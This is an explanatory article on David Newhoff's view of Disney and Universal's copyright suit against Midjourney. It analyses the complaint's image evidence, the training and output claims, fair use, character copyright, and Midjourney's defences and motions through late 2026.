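# David Newhoff on Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

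## Who is David Newhoff, and what did the studios accuse Midjourney of?

David Newhoff is a writer and copyright advocate whose blog, The Illusion of More, ran from December 2011 to December 2025. One of its later posts discusses a lawsuit that Disney and Universal filed on June 11, 2025 against Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells a generative AI image service. Generative AI, which Newhoff calls GAI, is software that produces text, images, video or music from a prompt after training on existing works. The studios claim that Midjourney copied their films to build the service, and that it now produces unlicensed pictures of their characters. Newhoff thought they had a very strong case.

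Newhoff spent more than twenty years in creative services and corporate communications before he turned to copyright policy, and he has worked with the Copyright Alliance, a Washington group that argues for copyright owners. His commentary is openly partisan, which matters when judging his forecasts. His book, *Who Invented Oscar Wilde? The Photograph at the Center of Modern American Copyright*, came out in 2020, according to Lost in the Stacks (2021), a library radio show that interviewed him. It is about a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case over a photographic portrait of Wilde. The Authors Guild describes the question before the justices as how an image made by a machine, in this case a camera, "could possibly be a work of human creativity".

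Newhoff's views on AI training predate the Midjourney suit and centre on fair use, the defence in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Lawyers call a use transformative when its purpose or character differs from the original's, which favours the defendant. In *"Fair Use" is Not a Great Business Plan*, published by The Illusion of More in early 2024, Newhoff warned AI companies against relying on the defence. Fair use is a response to an infringement claim, so he argued that a company that builds its business on it has assumed it will be sued. He doubted that the court would accept the defence in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI. But he opposed asking Congress to declare that training on unlicensed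 works can never be fair use, because he thought some developer might have facts that favour the defence.

Judges have since ruled both ways on fair use. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defense in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* explains that the defendant had used copyrighted material to train a product that competed directly with the original. On June 23 and 25, within two weeks of the Midjourney filing, two California judges found that training language models on authors' works was fair use on the facts before them. Both rulings were narrow, according to Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025).

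In *Major Film Studios File Copyright Suit Against Midjourney*, published by The Illusion of More after the suit was filed on June 11, 2025, Newhoff calls the case "a big deal." He thinks it is probably the slam dunk the studios imply, because any ordinary observer can see their characters in Midjourney's output. He does not see how the company can defend itself, and he assumes the parties will settle. He is much less sure that a studio victory would help independent artists and film crews, since the studios would presumably like to use the same technology.

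### The service and the warning letters

Newhoff was reading Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), which is 110 pages long without its exhibits. Seven companies filed it in the federal court for the Central District of California: Disney Enterprises, Marvel Characters, MVL Film Finance, Lucasfilm and Twentieth Century Fox on the Disney side, and Universal City Studios Productions and DreamWorks Animation on the Universal side. Chen and O'Brien (2025), in *Disney and Universal sue AI firm Midjourney for copyright infringement*, reported for the Associated Press that no major Hollywood company had sued a generative AI company before. A group of artists had already sued Midjourney, and in 2024 a court largely denied its motion to dismiss their infringement claims, as IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to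 Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* notes.

David Holz founded Midjourney in 2021 and launched the image service in February 2022 as a bot on the chat platform Discord. Subscribers now mostly need only the company's website, where they type a description and get back pictures they can download. Plans cost from $10 to $120 a month, and the cheapest buys roughly 200 images. The studios say Midjourney's revenue was above $200 million in 2023 and "reportedly" $300 million in 2024. They took these figures from press reports and statistics websites, so they are rough. The complaint also says Midjourney has nearly 21 million "users" in one place and nearly 21 million "subscribers" in another. The subscriber figure cannot be right, because 21 million people paying even $10 a month would bring in about $2.5 billion a year.

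The studios could only reconstruct how Midjourney trained its models, so they plead it "on information and belief", the legal phrase for what a party thinks is true but cannot yet prove. They allege that the company gathered images and video from the internet with scrapers and downloaders, filtered and reformatted them, which made further copies, and trained the model on the result. They also allege that the finished model itself contains copies of their works, in the legal sense of the word. For support they quote Holz, who said in a 2022 interview that Midjourney "grabs everything they can". He told *Forbes* the same year that the company had not sought consent for copyrighted work, since nobody could trace the owners of a hundred million images.

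The rest is an inference from the output that a system that draws Yoda accurately must have trained on pictures of Yoda. That seems sound, but it is less helpful in showing which copies Midjourney took, because stills, posters and fan art of Yoda are all over the internet.

Disney's lawyers wrote to Holz on November 4, 2024. They asked which Disney works Midjourney had trained on, told it to stop copying them without a licence, and asked what safeguards it had. On December 11 Midjourney replied that it was reviewing the letter, and Disney heard nothing more. Universal's lawyers sent a similar letter on May 30, 2025 and got no reply. The studios say Midjourney ignored both letters. That is fair for Disney, which waited seven months before suing, but less so for Universal, which sued twelve days after writing.

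Meanwhile, Midjourney had released version 7 of its image model in April 2025 and was about to release a video service. The studios say it could have limited the copying at any point, because it already blocks prompts for nudity and violence. They say it could reject prompts that ask for their characters or screen finished pictures before subscribers see them, and they allege that competing services do both. The law firm Sterne Kessler points out that Midjourney's moderation of other content has become evidence that it controls its output, so an AI company that filters some content may be worse off in court for having done so.

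### What the prompts produced

Most of the complaint consists of pictures. The studios set Midjourney's images beside their own and give the prompt that produced each one. The comparison is meant to show substantial similarity, the test of whether one work copies enough protected expression from another to infringe it. Many of the images do not copy a particular frame, but they can still infringe because a new picture of an existing film character is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, and the right to make those also belongs to the copyright owner.

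Some of the prompts include a character's name. "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber" produced a downloadable image of Darth Vader. If the studios had only examples like this, Midjourney could say that its customers were deliberately seeking infringing images.

Other prompts don't name a character. The studios typed "Superhero fight scene" and got Spider-Man, and typed "Pixar" and got Sulley, the blue monster from *Monsters, Inc.* The studios also use examples from an article that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, a film artist, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Marcus and Southen asked version 6 of Midjourney for a "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" and got Universal's Minions. Their prompt "screencap" produced Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa from *Frozen*.

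The prompts that don't name a character help the studios more than the Vader picture does, because they make it harder to blame the customer for the copying. But some are stronger evidence than others. The prompt with goggles and overalls comes close to describing a Minion, while "Superhero fight scene" could produce any number of invented heroes. The studios also say that Midjourney reproduces their characters "consistently", but they don't say how many attempts each picture took. The exhibits therefore show that the service can reproduce the characters, but not how often it does so for users who aren't trying to get them.

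Midjourney's website has a public gallery, the Explore page, which displays pictures the service has made for subscribers, along with their prompts. Visitors can search it without paying. The studios ran 32 searches there, from "Iron Man" to "Kung Fu Panda", and printed the results. Only the copyright owner may show a protected image to the public, so the studios treat the display itself as infringement. They also argue that the page works as advertising, and that Midjourney can hardly claim not to know what its service produces, since they say it curates the search results.

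### Direct infringement, and a fallback

The first count is direct infringement, which means doing without permission something only the copyright owner may do, such as copying, adapting, displaying or distributing a work. The studios' training-based claim is that Midjourney infringed by copying films to build its model, and their output-based claim is that the pictures the model produces also infringe. Losing the training-based claim would not end the studios' case, because a court could accept fair use for the training and still find that a picture of Darth Vader infringes.

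The second count is secondary infringement, or liability for infringement that someone else commits. The studios plead it only as an alternative to their main position, which is that Midjourney itself makes the pictures. They expect Midjourney to reply that the subscriber who types the prompt makes the copy, and they argue that Midjourney would then be liable for its subscribers' infringement. This count covers only the output, since subscribers took no part in the training.

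The studios allege both forms of secondary liability, vicarious and contributory. Vicarious liability applies to a defendant that has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it. The evidence of control is Midjourney's existing filters and its terms of service, which let it cut off repeat infringers, and the evidence of profit is its subscriptions. Contributory liability applies to a defendant that knows of the infringement and materially contributes to it or encourages it. The letters matter most for this claim, because after November 2024 Midjourney had a list of Disney characters.

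The studios never mention fair use, which is a defense for Midjourney to raise. But Sterne Kessler notes that they prepare for it by alleging that Midjourney undercuts companies that pay to license the studios' characters, which bears on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market. Midjourney did not respond publicly on the day the studios sued. Chen and O'Brien reported that when a user asked whether the suit endangered the company, Holz said he thought it would "be around for a very long time".

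### How much money is at stake

A copyright owner who wins can claim either its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which need no proof of loss. Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, a court may ordinarily award statutory damages of between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The letters also matter because a company that continues after a warning looks wilful, which could expose it to the higher limit.

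The usual estimate takes about 150 works at $150,000 each, which makes $22.5 million. AI Magazine (2025) did a version of this sum, citing an exhibit of more than 150 works and a total that could top $20 million. This is too low, because it leaves out Universal. Disney's list has 163 entries, one of them a repeat, and Universal's has 37. That makes 199 works:

199 × $150,000 = $29.85 million

If a court found infringement but no wilfulness, the ceiling would drop to 199 × $30,000, or just under $6 million.

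The total of 199 could change. Disney and Universal call their lists non-exhaustive, so they may add titles. A court might also count fewer. The entries are films and episodes, not characters, and 47 of them are *Simpsons* titles. Universal lists *Despicable Me* twice, as a film and as a DVD release. Section 504 treats all the parts of a compilation or derivative work as one work, so Midjourney could argue that some entries should be counted together.

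Although the studios plead that every act of infringement is separate and distinct, they seek statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. A million images of Shrek would therefore expose Midjourney to the same maximum as one, but the number of images could well affect how much a court awarded within that limit.

Based on reported figures, $29.85 million is about a tenth of Midjourney's 2024 revenue, which a company could survive. The studios may instead choose actual damages and profits, which have no fixed limit, and they also want their legal fees and an injunction. The injunction is probably the more serious threat. It would bar Midjourney from copying, displaying or distributing the studios' works, and from offering its image service or upcoming video service without "appropriate copyright protection measures".

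## Why does Newhoff think the copied characters make the case strong?

Newhoff thinks the case is strong because of the pictures. In his post on The Illusion of More, he notes that the complaint "hardly expounds upon legal arguments" but presents evidence that Midjourney wilfully violated the studios' rights to copy, adapt, display and distribute their works. He considers this approach a strength. If the law is as settled as the studios say, they mostly have to show what Midjourney did.

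Newhoff argues that the studios' works went into Midjourney's system as training material and come out again when a user types a simple prompt. He finds the evidence compelling on both points, so he reads the suit as challenging both the training and the output. The evidence on output is better, though, because anyone can look at the pictures, whereas the studios had to infer the training from the pictures and from Holz's interviews.

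Newhoff then points out that Midjourney's pictures reproduce "expressive details like lighting and production design" from the films as well as the characters. A user who asks for Darth Vader can get him aboard a Star Wars ship, lit as he would be in a film. Users rarely ask for such details. Someone who types "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber" names a character, a place and a weapon, but does not say how to light the corridor or what its walls look like. If those details match the film, the system probably learned them from the film or from stills. The studios can also claim these details in addition to the character, since the set and lighting of a shot are part of the film's expression.

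Nobody owns dim light in a metal corridor, however, so the studios would need a closer match than that. Some prompts also ask outright for the look of the film, such as "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie", which Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory highlights in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (2025). The result may well infringe, but it is weaker evidence of what Midjourney copies unasked.

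Finally, Newhoff says that Midjourney displays the pictures to promote its product. Sterne Kessler's *The Media Empire Strikes Back* adds that the company automatically places many of them on its Explore page. This helps the studios because the display claim does not depend on who made the picture. Even if a court decided that the subscriber made the image of Vader, Midjourney would still have shown it to the public.

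### Training-based and output-based claims

To prove infringement, a copyright owner must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression from the work. The studios have to prove different acts of copying for their training-based and output-based claims.

In a training-based claim, the copies at issue are those a developer makes while gathering and processing its data. The legal scholars Nguyen and Porter call this an input claim. It can succeed even if the finished model never produces anything that resembles the plaintiff's work. But the evidence is on the developer's computers. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved a procedure, which both sides had agreed to, for giving the studios access to it. Midjourney must copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios'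 lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). So the training-based claim was still active fifteen months after the studios sued, and the data should show which of their works Midjourney used. If it used the films, or stills from them, most of the remaining argument would be about fair use.

In an output-based claim, the studios must show that a particular picture is substantially similar to their work and that Midjourney is legally responsible for it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the California court hearing this case, uses a two-part test for similarity. The first part is an objective comparison of the protected elements, which a judge can decide before trial. The second is whether an ordinary person would find the two works similar in overall concept and feel, which is a question for the jury, and Disney and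 Universal have demanded one. Newhoff's remark that "any ordinary observer" can see the copying is therefore close to the legal standard, and the pictures themselves are most of the proof.

But Newhoff mentions in a footnote that a work someone creates independently does not infringe, however similar it is to an existing one. An artist who had never come across *Star Wars* could draw Darth Vader without infringing Lucasfilm's copyright. The training evidence therefore also helps the output-based claim, because a system trained on pictures of Vader did not create its version independently.

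That would remain true even if the court held the training lawful, because courts judge fair use separately for each use. Similarly, someone who lawfully buys a novel can still infringe by printing copies of it.

The output evidence could also weaken the defence of the training. Judges who have found training to be fair use were considering text models whose output did not resemble the books they had trained on. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) suggests that the studios' approach may undercut that reasoning. Newhoff is blunter in The Illusion of More's *Public Knowledge Post on AI & Fair Use Misses the Mark*, where he writes that one of those rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, "likely predicts almost nothing" about the Midjourney case. The facts do differ, but "almost nothing" seems too strong, since Midjourney can still borrow the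 argument that training has a different purpose from watching a film.

In *Fair Use May Shield LLM Training Using Copyrighted Materials* (2025), Aaron Nodolf, a lawyer at Michael Best, says he thinks copyright owners probably have a stronger case when they sue over output, because they can point to something specific. But every output is different, and Bloomberg Government explains that plaintiffs will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately and may find it harder to get very large awards. Anthropic's agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion followed scrutiny of how it had acquired its training data, which included books from pirate libraries.

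Newhoff reads the suit as being about both training data and output. The Georgetown Law Tech Institute described it as a new front in the fight over training data, while Bloomberg's report treats output as the studios' main target. Newhoff's reading fits the complaint better because the direct infringement count covers both.

### How copyright protects Darth Vader

Joshua Weigensberg, a partner at the law firm Pryor Cashman, told *Variety* that this is "really a case about distinctive original characters" (Pryor Cashman, *Weigensberg Comments on Key Implications of Disney v. Midjourney*). US courts protect some characters separately from the works they appear in. *The Character Without an Author* (Vallens, 2026) gives Rocky, Godzilla, E.T. and James Bond as examples. If copyright protected only the films, the studios would have to match each Midjourney picture to something in a particular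 film, which would often be hard.

The Ninth Circuit set out its test in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a car. Mark Towle sold replicas of the Batmobile through a business called Gotham Garage, and DC Comics sued him. The court ruled that the Batmobile was itself a protectable character, as Cyberlaw Clinic's *DC Comics Wins Copyright Protection for Batmobile* (2015) explains. But it also warned that not every character in a comic, television programme or film qualifies, a caution that Henry (2015), in *Holy Copyrightability, Batman!*, quotes. JD Supra's *Holy Copyright, Batman!* gives the three requirements:

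1. The character must have "physical as well as conceptual qualities".
2. It must be "sufficiently delineated" for people to recognise it as the same character whenever it appears, although its appearance can change.
3. It must be "especially distinctive" and contain "some unique elements of expression". A stock character does not qualify.

The Batmobile met all three. It had bat-like motifs, high-tech weapons and a jet-black body, and the stories always presented it as "swift, cunning, strong and elusive", according to IPWatchdog's *To the Batmobile! Copyright Saves the Day in Gotham City* (2015). Its design had changed over the decades, but the trial judge gave more weight to the consistent impression it made.

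Darth Vader is an easier case than a car. He has a physical form, with a helmet, mask, cape and chest control panel. He also has conceptual qualities, as a fallen Jedi knight who serves the Emperor and hunts down rebels. He therefore meets the first requirement, as almost any film character would.

The second requirement is consistency, and Vader does change. Several actors have played him, he takes off the mask at the end of *Return of the Jedi*, and he turns against the Emperor. Older rulings suggest that these changes don't matter. One court held in 1995 that Bond remained the same character despite changes of actor, and another held in 1998 that Godzilla remained the same character after turning from malevolent to benevolent. Jenner & Block (2015) discussed both decisions in an article on *Towle*. The firm now represents the studios, but the decisions came long before this dispute.

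The third requirement excludes characters who are only types, such as a tall villain in a black cape, whom anyone may draw. Vader has a particular helmet, breathing apparatus, costume and history, so it is hard to imagine a court finding that he fails this requirement.

The studios must still show that a given picture copies the traits that make the character distinctive. In *Petition for Writ, Towle v. DC Comics*, Towle asked the Supreme Court to take his case, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had skipped this step and never analysed whether his cars copied any protectable expression. He also argued that it had extended character protection further than any other circuit allowed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the test stands in California.

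This step is a formality for a near-perfect image of Vader. It could matter more for Loki, whom Midjourney generated in response to the prompt "screencap". Loki comes from Norse myth, and Marvel owns only what it added to him. A picture of Loki therefore probably infringes if it shows Marvel's costume and horned helmet, but does not if it shows a different trickster god of that name.

Newhoff assumes, without applying this test, that the characters are "iconic IP belonging to the studios". That assumption is safe for Vader, Yoda or Homer Simpson. A court would have to examine the less distinctive characters one at a time, and his "slam dunk" is less certain for them.

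### How the evidence compares with other AI lawsuits

Newhoff takes one of his main points from Aaron Moss, a lawyer who writes the blog Copyright Lately. As Newhoff reports on The Illusion of More, Moss argues that this case differs from the other AI copyright suits, about 40 of which were then active, in how much of the copying the studios can show in pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Midjourney just awaken the sleeping giant?* (2025) supports him. It counted 41 suits that same week, most of which did not allege infringing output.

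Darius Gambino, a lawyer at Saul Ewing, had a similar reaction. He said that of all the pending suits, this complaint was probably the one "that tells the best story" (Miller, 2025, *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney*, published by the legal news service MLex).

Newhoff agrees with Moss but thinks the contrast holds best against other cases about visual art, where plaintiffs have relied more on the assumption that training infringes than on obviously infringing pictures. Outside visual art, he says the plaintiffs suing Suno, Udio and OpenAI also have substantial evidence of copying in the output. The major record labels sued Suno and Udio, which are music generators, in 2024. In The Illusion of More's *Music Making Gen AI*, he says the labels presented several Udio tracks that are substantially similar to famous recordings. In the OpenAI case, the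 New York Times submitted 100 examples of articles that ChatGPT had allegedly regurgitated.

So the studios were not the first to show infringing output, but they have the advantage of having obtained it easily. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI replied that the newspaper's investigator had obtained the articles only by extraordinary methods that broke its terms of use. Anthropic made a related argument when music publishers sued it over song lyrics, saying that producing them took specific prompts and that guardrails could prevent it. Midjourney would have difficulty calling the prompt "Superhero fight scene" an extraordinary method. Complete Music Update (2025) also considers the output claims against Midjourney arguably stronger because the images so clearly contain the studios' characters.

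Several commentators go further and say that copying characters looks like an intended feature of Midjourney rather than a flaw. That is plausible, since subscribers enjoy making pictures of characters they know. But an intended feature should work most of the time, and neither the exhibits nor the training data can show whether this one does. To find out, someone would have to run the same ordinary prompts many times and count how often a protected character appeared.

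### Copying a character and imitating a style

Newhoff's argument applies when a protected work goes in and a recognisable copy comes out, which he does not expect to be typical. In *Generative AI is a lot Like a Video Tape Recorder, No?*, an earlier post on The Illusion of More, he writes that it is reasonable to expect most of what these systems produce to be non-infringing. He calls this a pitfall for people who hope that copyright can deal with the threat from AI output. He also writes that he knows of no authority that "broadly shields the developer from liability" when a particular work goes in and a potentially infringing copy comes out. These views are consistent because a service can be liable for its pictures of Vader even if 99 of every 100 pictures it makes are lawful.

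Those lawful pictures can still harm artists. In The Illusion of More's *Finding Fair Use for GAI Training is Highly Problematic*, Newhoff gives the example of the singer Alex Warren. A music generator that produces Warren's song "Ordinary" has copied it, but one that produces new music in his style has not copied any particular song. Newhoff concedes that the new music is not, strictly speaking, a threat to the market value of "Ordinary". Copyright law does not clearly prevent this kind of imitation, even if it could in theory make Warren himself unnecessary.

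The copied characters matter because copyright protects expression and leaves ideas and styles free for everyone. Although characters and styles both persist from one work to the next, a character like Vader is a fixed set of particular traits, while a style is a way of making things that could produce any number of different characters. When the studios typed "Pixar" as a prompt, they got Sulley, who belongs to Disney. If Midjourney had drawn a new furry monster with the same big eyes and soft lighting, it would have imitated Pixar just as plainly, but Disney would have had little basis for a claim.

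Famous characters are also what an image model is most likely to reproduce. Models tend to memorise things that appear many times in their training data under the same distinctive description, and the internet has an enormous number of pictures labelled "Darth Vader". A model can learn what these pictures have in common without storing any one of them, and those common features are roughly what the law protects as the character. A model is much less likely to reproduce a painting that appears online once or twice with a vague caption.

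Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, draws a narrower conclusion than Newhoff from the same evidence. He told Miller that he has long considered cartoon characters "the toughest problem for AI companies", because an image of Darth Vader is likely to infringe. He accepted that the complaint contains good examples, but called the problem "a very specific and isolated problem, not a general indictment of image AIs". He also rejected the studios' claim, which Newhoff accepts, that Midjourney produces such pictures wilfully.

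Lemley represents Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator and is a defendant alongside Midjourney in the artists' lawsuit. He disclosed that work in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024). He had also argued, in a 2021 article with Bryan Casey, that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on copyrighted material. His concession about Vader is more credible than his claim that the problem is isolated, because the concession goes against his client's interest.

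Lemley and Newhoff agree about the pictures themselves. Whether the problem is isolated depends partly on how often protected characters appear in ordinary use, which neither of them knows, and also on which claim succeeds. If the studios win only on output, Midjourney might be able to block their characters and keep selling everything else. The injunction the studios want would allow a service with suitable copyright protections. A win on training would have a much broader effect, because it would call the model itself into question, even when it draws things no studio owns.

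## Can Midjourney defend itself, and has the case gone as Newhoff expected?

In June 2025, Newhoff wrote on The Illusion of More that he didn't see how Midjourney could defend itself, and so assumed the case would settle. It had not settled by the end of October 2026. Midjourney had a serious fair use argument for its training and a good chance of defeating one of the studios' fallback claims, but it had a much weaker defense for the pictures that had impressed Newhoff in the first place.

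Midjourney (2025) answered the complaint on August 6, 2025, denying infringement and listing seven defences, starting with fair use. Several others are routine, such as that the studios may not own every work they listed, or that any copying was too slight to matter. Midjourney also says that the studios or their agents made some of the pictures in the complaint, and so cannot object to them. That would be a real problem for the studios if they had no other examples, but the case involves tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with their works, according to a court ruling of June 15, 2026 that the law professor Rebecca Tushnet discusses in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026).

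### Fair use and the training

Midjourney says it trained its models on billions of publicly available images paired with text descriptions, and that only a small fraction of those images may contain frames from the studios' films and shows. Training encodes statistical relationships between words and visual features, which the model uses to build a new image from a user's prompt rather than retrieve a stored one. Midjourney compares this to how people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques through practice.

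Even if this account is accurate, Midjourney had to copy the images to train on them, so it has to rely on fair use. The comparison with a human learner also does little to excuse the output, because an artist who learned to draw Darth Vader by practising would still infringe by selling pictures of him.

Newhoff set out his own fair use analysis in 2024 in The Illusion of More's *Music Making Gen AI*, about the music generator Udio. He thought the second and third factors clearly favoured the record labels, because recordings are highly expressive and Udio seemed to have copied whole ones. Films are just as expressive, but Midjourney may do better than Udio on the third factor because a still is a tiny part of a film.

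Newhoff expected the main dispute to be over the first and fourth fair use factors. The first covers whether a use is transformative and whether it is commercial. The best precedent for AI developers is the Google Books case, in which a federal appeals court let Google scan whole books to build a search tool. Newhoff considers that the outer limit of fair use. He also thinks the Supreme Court may have tightened the limit in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of Prince. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and the foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, as the photographer did with her pictures. Udio copied recordings to produce more recordings, so Newhoff saw little resemblance to Google Books. The same reasoning would apply to Midjourney, which copied pictures to produce more pictures.

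On the fourth factor, harm to the market, Newhoff argued that a product meant to replace the originals will almost inevitably harm their value, and that failing to pay for a licence is itself a potential harm. He also recognised that Udio could reply that, if its songs are new, they replace existing recordings no more than a Beyoncé song replaces a Taylor Swift song.

Newhoff conceded that a developer would have a stronger case if it could show it was providing a tool for creators. He didn't think Udio could, because it let any consumer make a song with a few basic prompts. Midjourney makes this argument. It says its users often experiment at length, and that their images have won awards and served as the basis for set designs in an Oscar-winning film. That is better evidence than he expected from Udio, but a one-word prompt like "Pixar" involves no such experimentation.

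Newhoff also argues, more radically, that fair use exists to promote authorship, that authors are human, and that a product replacing them therefore cannot qualify. He assumed that courts would avoid this question and work through the four factors. The judges did so in the two rulings Midjourney relies on, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both from June 2025.

Both judges found training language models on books highly transformative, but neither ruled on infringing output. In *Bartz*, the authors did not claim that Anthropic's model had given its users infringing copies, and Judge William Alsup noted that they would have a different case if it had. In *Kadrey*, testing could not get Meta's model to produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books. Both cases are very different from one about a service that produces recognisable pictures of Spider-Man.

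The two rulings have mixed implications for Newhoff's view of the fourth factor. Both judges rejected his argument that a developer harms authors by not paying for a training licence. But Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey*, thought that training would often be unlawful where it lets a developer flood the market with competing works, even if those works copy nothing. He ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered too little evidence of this. The studios could offer more, although neither ruling binds the judge in the Midjourney case.

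Fair use looks much weaker as a defence of the pictures themselves, because a new picture of Darth Vader serves much the same purpose as the old ones. Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman told the Copyright Office that training is fair use. But in a passage that The Illusion of More quotes, they call AI systems lawful competition when the systems' outputs are "not substantially similar to any work" in the training data. Many of the pictures in the complaint would not meet that condition.

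The studios can also point to a market for licensed AI pictures. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* describes an agreement that authorised OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to use characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. If one AI company will agree to a licence for these characters, another that uses them without paying plausibly harms that market.

More fair use rulings are on the way. In late October 2026, Midjourney and Runway, which makes video models, asked to file a 35-page brief supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York cases brought by authors and news publishers. They argued that generative AI encourages human creativity and that the public benefits of training weigh strongly towards fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). The judge had not yet ruled. The appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*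 was also pending in mid-2026, according to Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026). The artists' suit against Midjourney is factually closer to the studios' case, but its class certification and summary judgment hearing has been moved to September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

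### Who makes the picture?

Midjourney's main reply to the output-based claim is that its users make the pictures. The company calls its platform "an instrument for user expression" that produces images only when users direct it to.

Courts generally hold a company directly liable only if it caused the copying itself, so the owner of a photocopier does not infringe every time a customer copies a book. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), a case about photographs on a property website, the Ninth Circuit looked for evidence that Zillow had exercised control beyond the general running of its site, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

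Midjourney's defense is strongest under this test when a subscriber types "Darth Vader", because the subscriber has chosen the character. It is weaker when the prompt is "Superhero fight scene", because the subscriber didn't ask for Spider-Man. The photocopier comparison is weak in either case, because a photocopier's customer supplies the book, while a Midjourney subscriber supplies only words and the character's likeness comes from a model that Midjourney trained.

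The mix of prompts therefore matters, and the court record may eventually show it. Tushnet reports that the two sides were finalising a method for sampling subscribers' prompts, which should show how often protected characters appear much better than the complaint does. The sample could help either side, since millions of requests for Vader by name would show copying on an enormous scale but also support Midjourney's claim that its users are responsible.

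Midjourney also wanted the prompts that the studios had tried but left out of the complaint, which would show how hard the studios had to work to get their examples. The court refused because the choice of prompts would reveal the thinking of the studios' lawyers. Tushnet thinks this is a step in the wrong direction because finding out how easily the system infringes becomes harder. The effect is probably limited, since Midjourney can, as the court pointed out, look for the studios' prompts in its own records.

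A related argument is that a Midjourney picture may not be the user's finished work. Someone might generate Vader as a first sketch and then change him beyond recognition, or put him in a parody. Midjourney says it cannot know whether an image infringes until a copyright owner complains and it learns how the user is using it. It lists fan art, experimentation and social criticism as legitimate reasons for making such pictures.

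Some of these uses are surely lawful, but they do not give Midjourney a general defence. The right to copy covers drafts as well as finished works. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) that an intermediate copy can infringe even if the final product does not, although it found the copying in that case fair. A company that sells copies also cannot always rely on its customers' good purposes. In 1996 another appeals court ruled against a commercial copy shop that had made course packs for students to use in their studies.

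Midjourney's last defence is that the studios should have used its takedown procedure and sent it the addresses of specific images. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects online services from damages for material their users post if the services meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material when the owner reports it. Bloomberg Government found no consensus among lawyers about this defence. The defence fits the Explore page better than it fits image generation, because Congress wrote the law for services that store what users upload, and taking down one picture of Vader does not stop the model from producing another.

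### Contributory infringement, from Betamax to Cox

If the court decides that users make the pictures, the studios will have to rely on secondary infringement. Before the studios sued, Newhoff had considered the best-known defence to that claim, which comes from *Sony v. Universal* (1984). In that case, Universal and Disney tried to hold Sony liable because people used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court decided that recording a programme to watch it later was fair use. This gave the recorder substantial lawful uses, so Sony was not liable just for selling it to people who might also infringe.

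In *Generative AI is a lot Like a Video Tape Recorder, No?*, on The Illusion of More, Newhoff gives three reasons why this ruling does not automatically protect AI companies:

1. Sony did not build its recorder by copying millions of films and programmes.
2. The court in 1984 knew what the recorder was for, while the purpose of a given AI system may still be unclear.
3. Sony could not change a recorder after selling it, but an AI company can keep revising its service.

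The second reason is weak against Midjourney, which plainly makes pictures, most of them probably lawful. The third is much stronger, because Midjourney runs every prompt on its own system and could add a filter at any time. It admits that it can moderate prompts and that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works, though it denies that the law requires any.

The Supreme Court made the studios' task harder in March 2026 with its ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Lower courts had held Cox, a broadband provider, liable for its customers' file-sharing, as Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) explains. The justices ruled that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Continuing to provide the service despite knowing about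 the infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

This makes the studios' warning letters much less useful for the contributory claim, because under the older test Midjourney's knowledge would have been half of what the studios had to prove.

In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney answered on August 25 that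 the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and other people's actions, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

Midjourney has a good chance of defeating the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement. The service has obvious lawful uses, so the studios need evidence that Midjourney encouraged infringement. Midjourney pointed out in its answer that the complaint gave no examples of the marketing it alleged. The studios' best evidence is probably the Explore page, since it shows visitors the prompts as well as the pictures. It is debatable whether the page encourages people to infringe or merely shows them what others have done.

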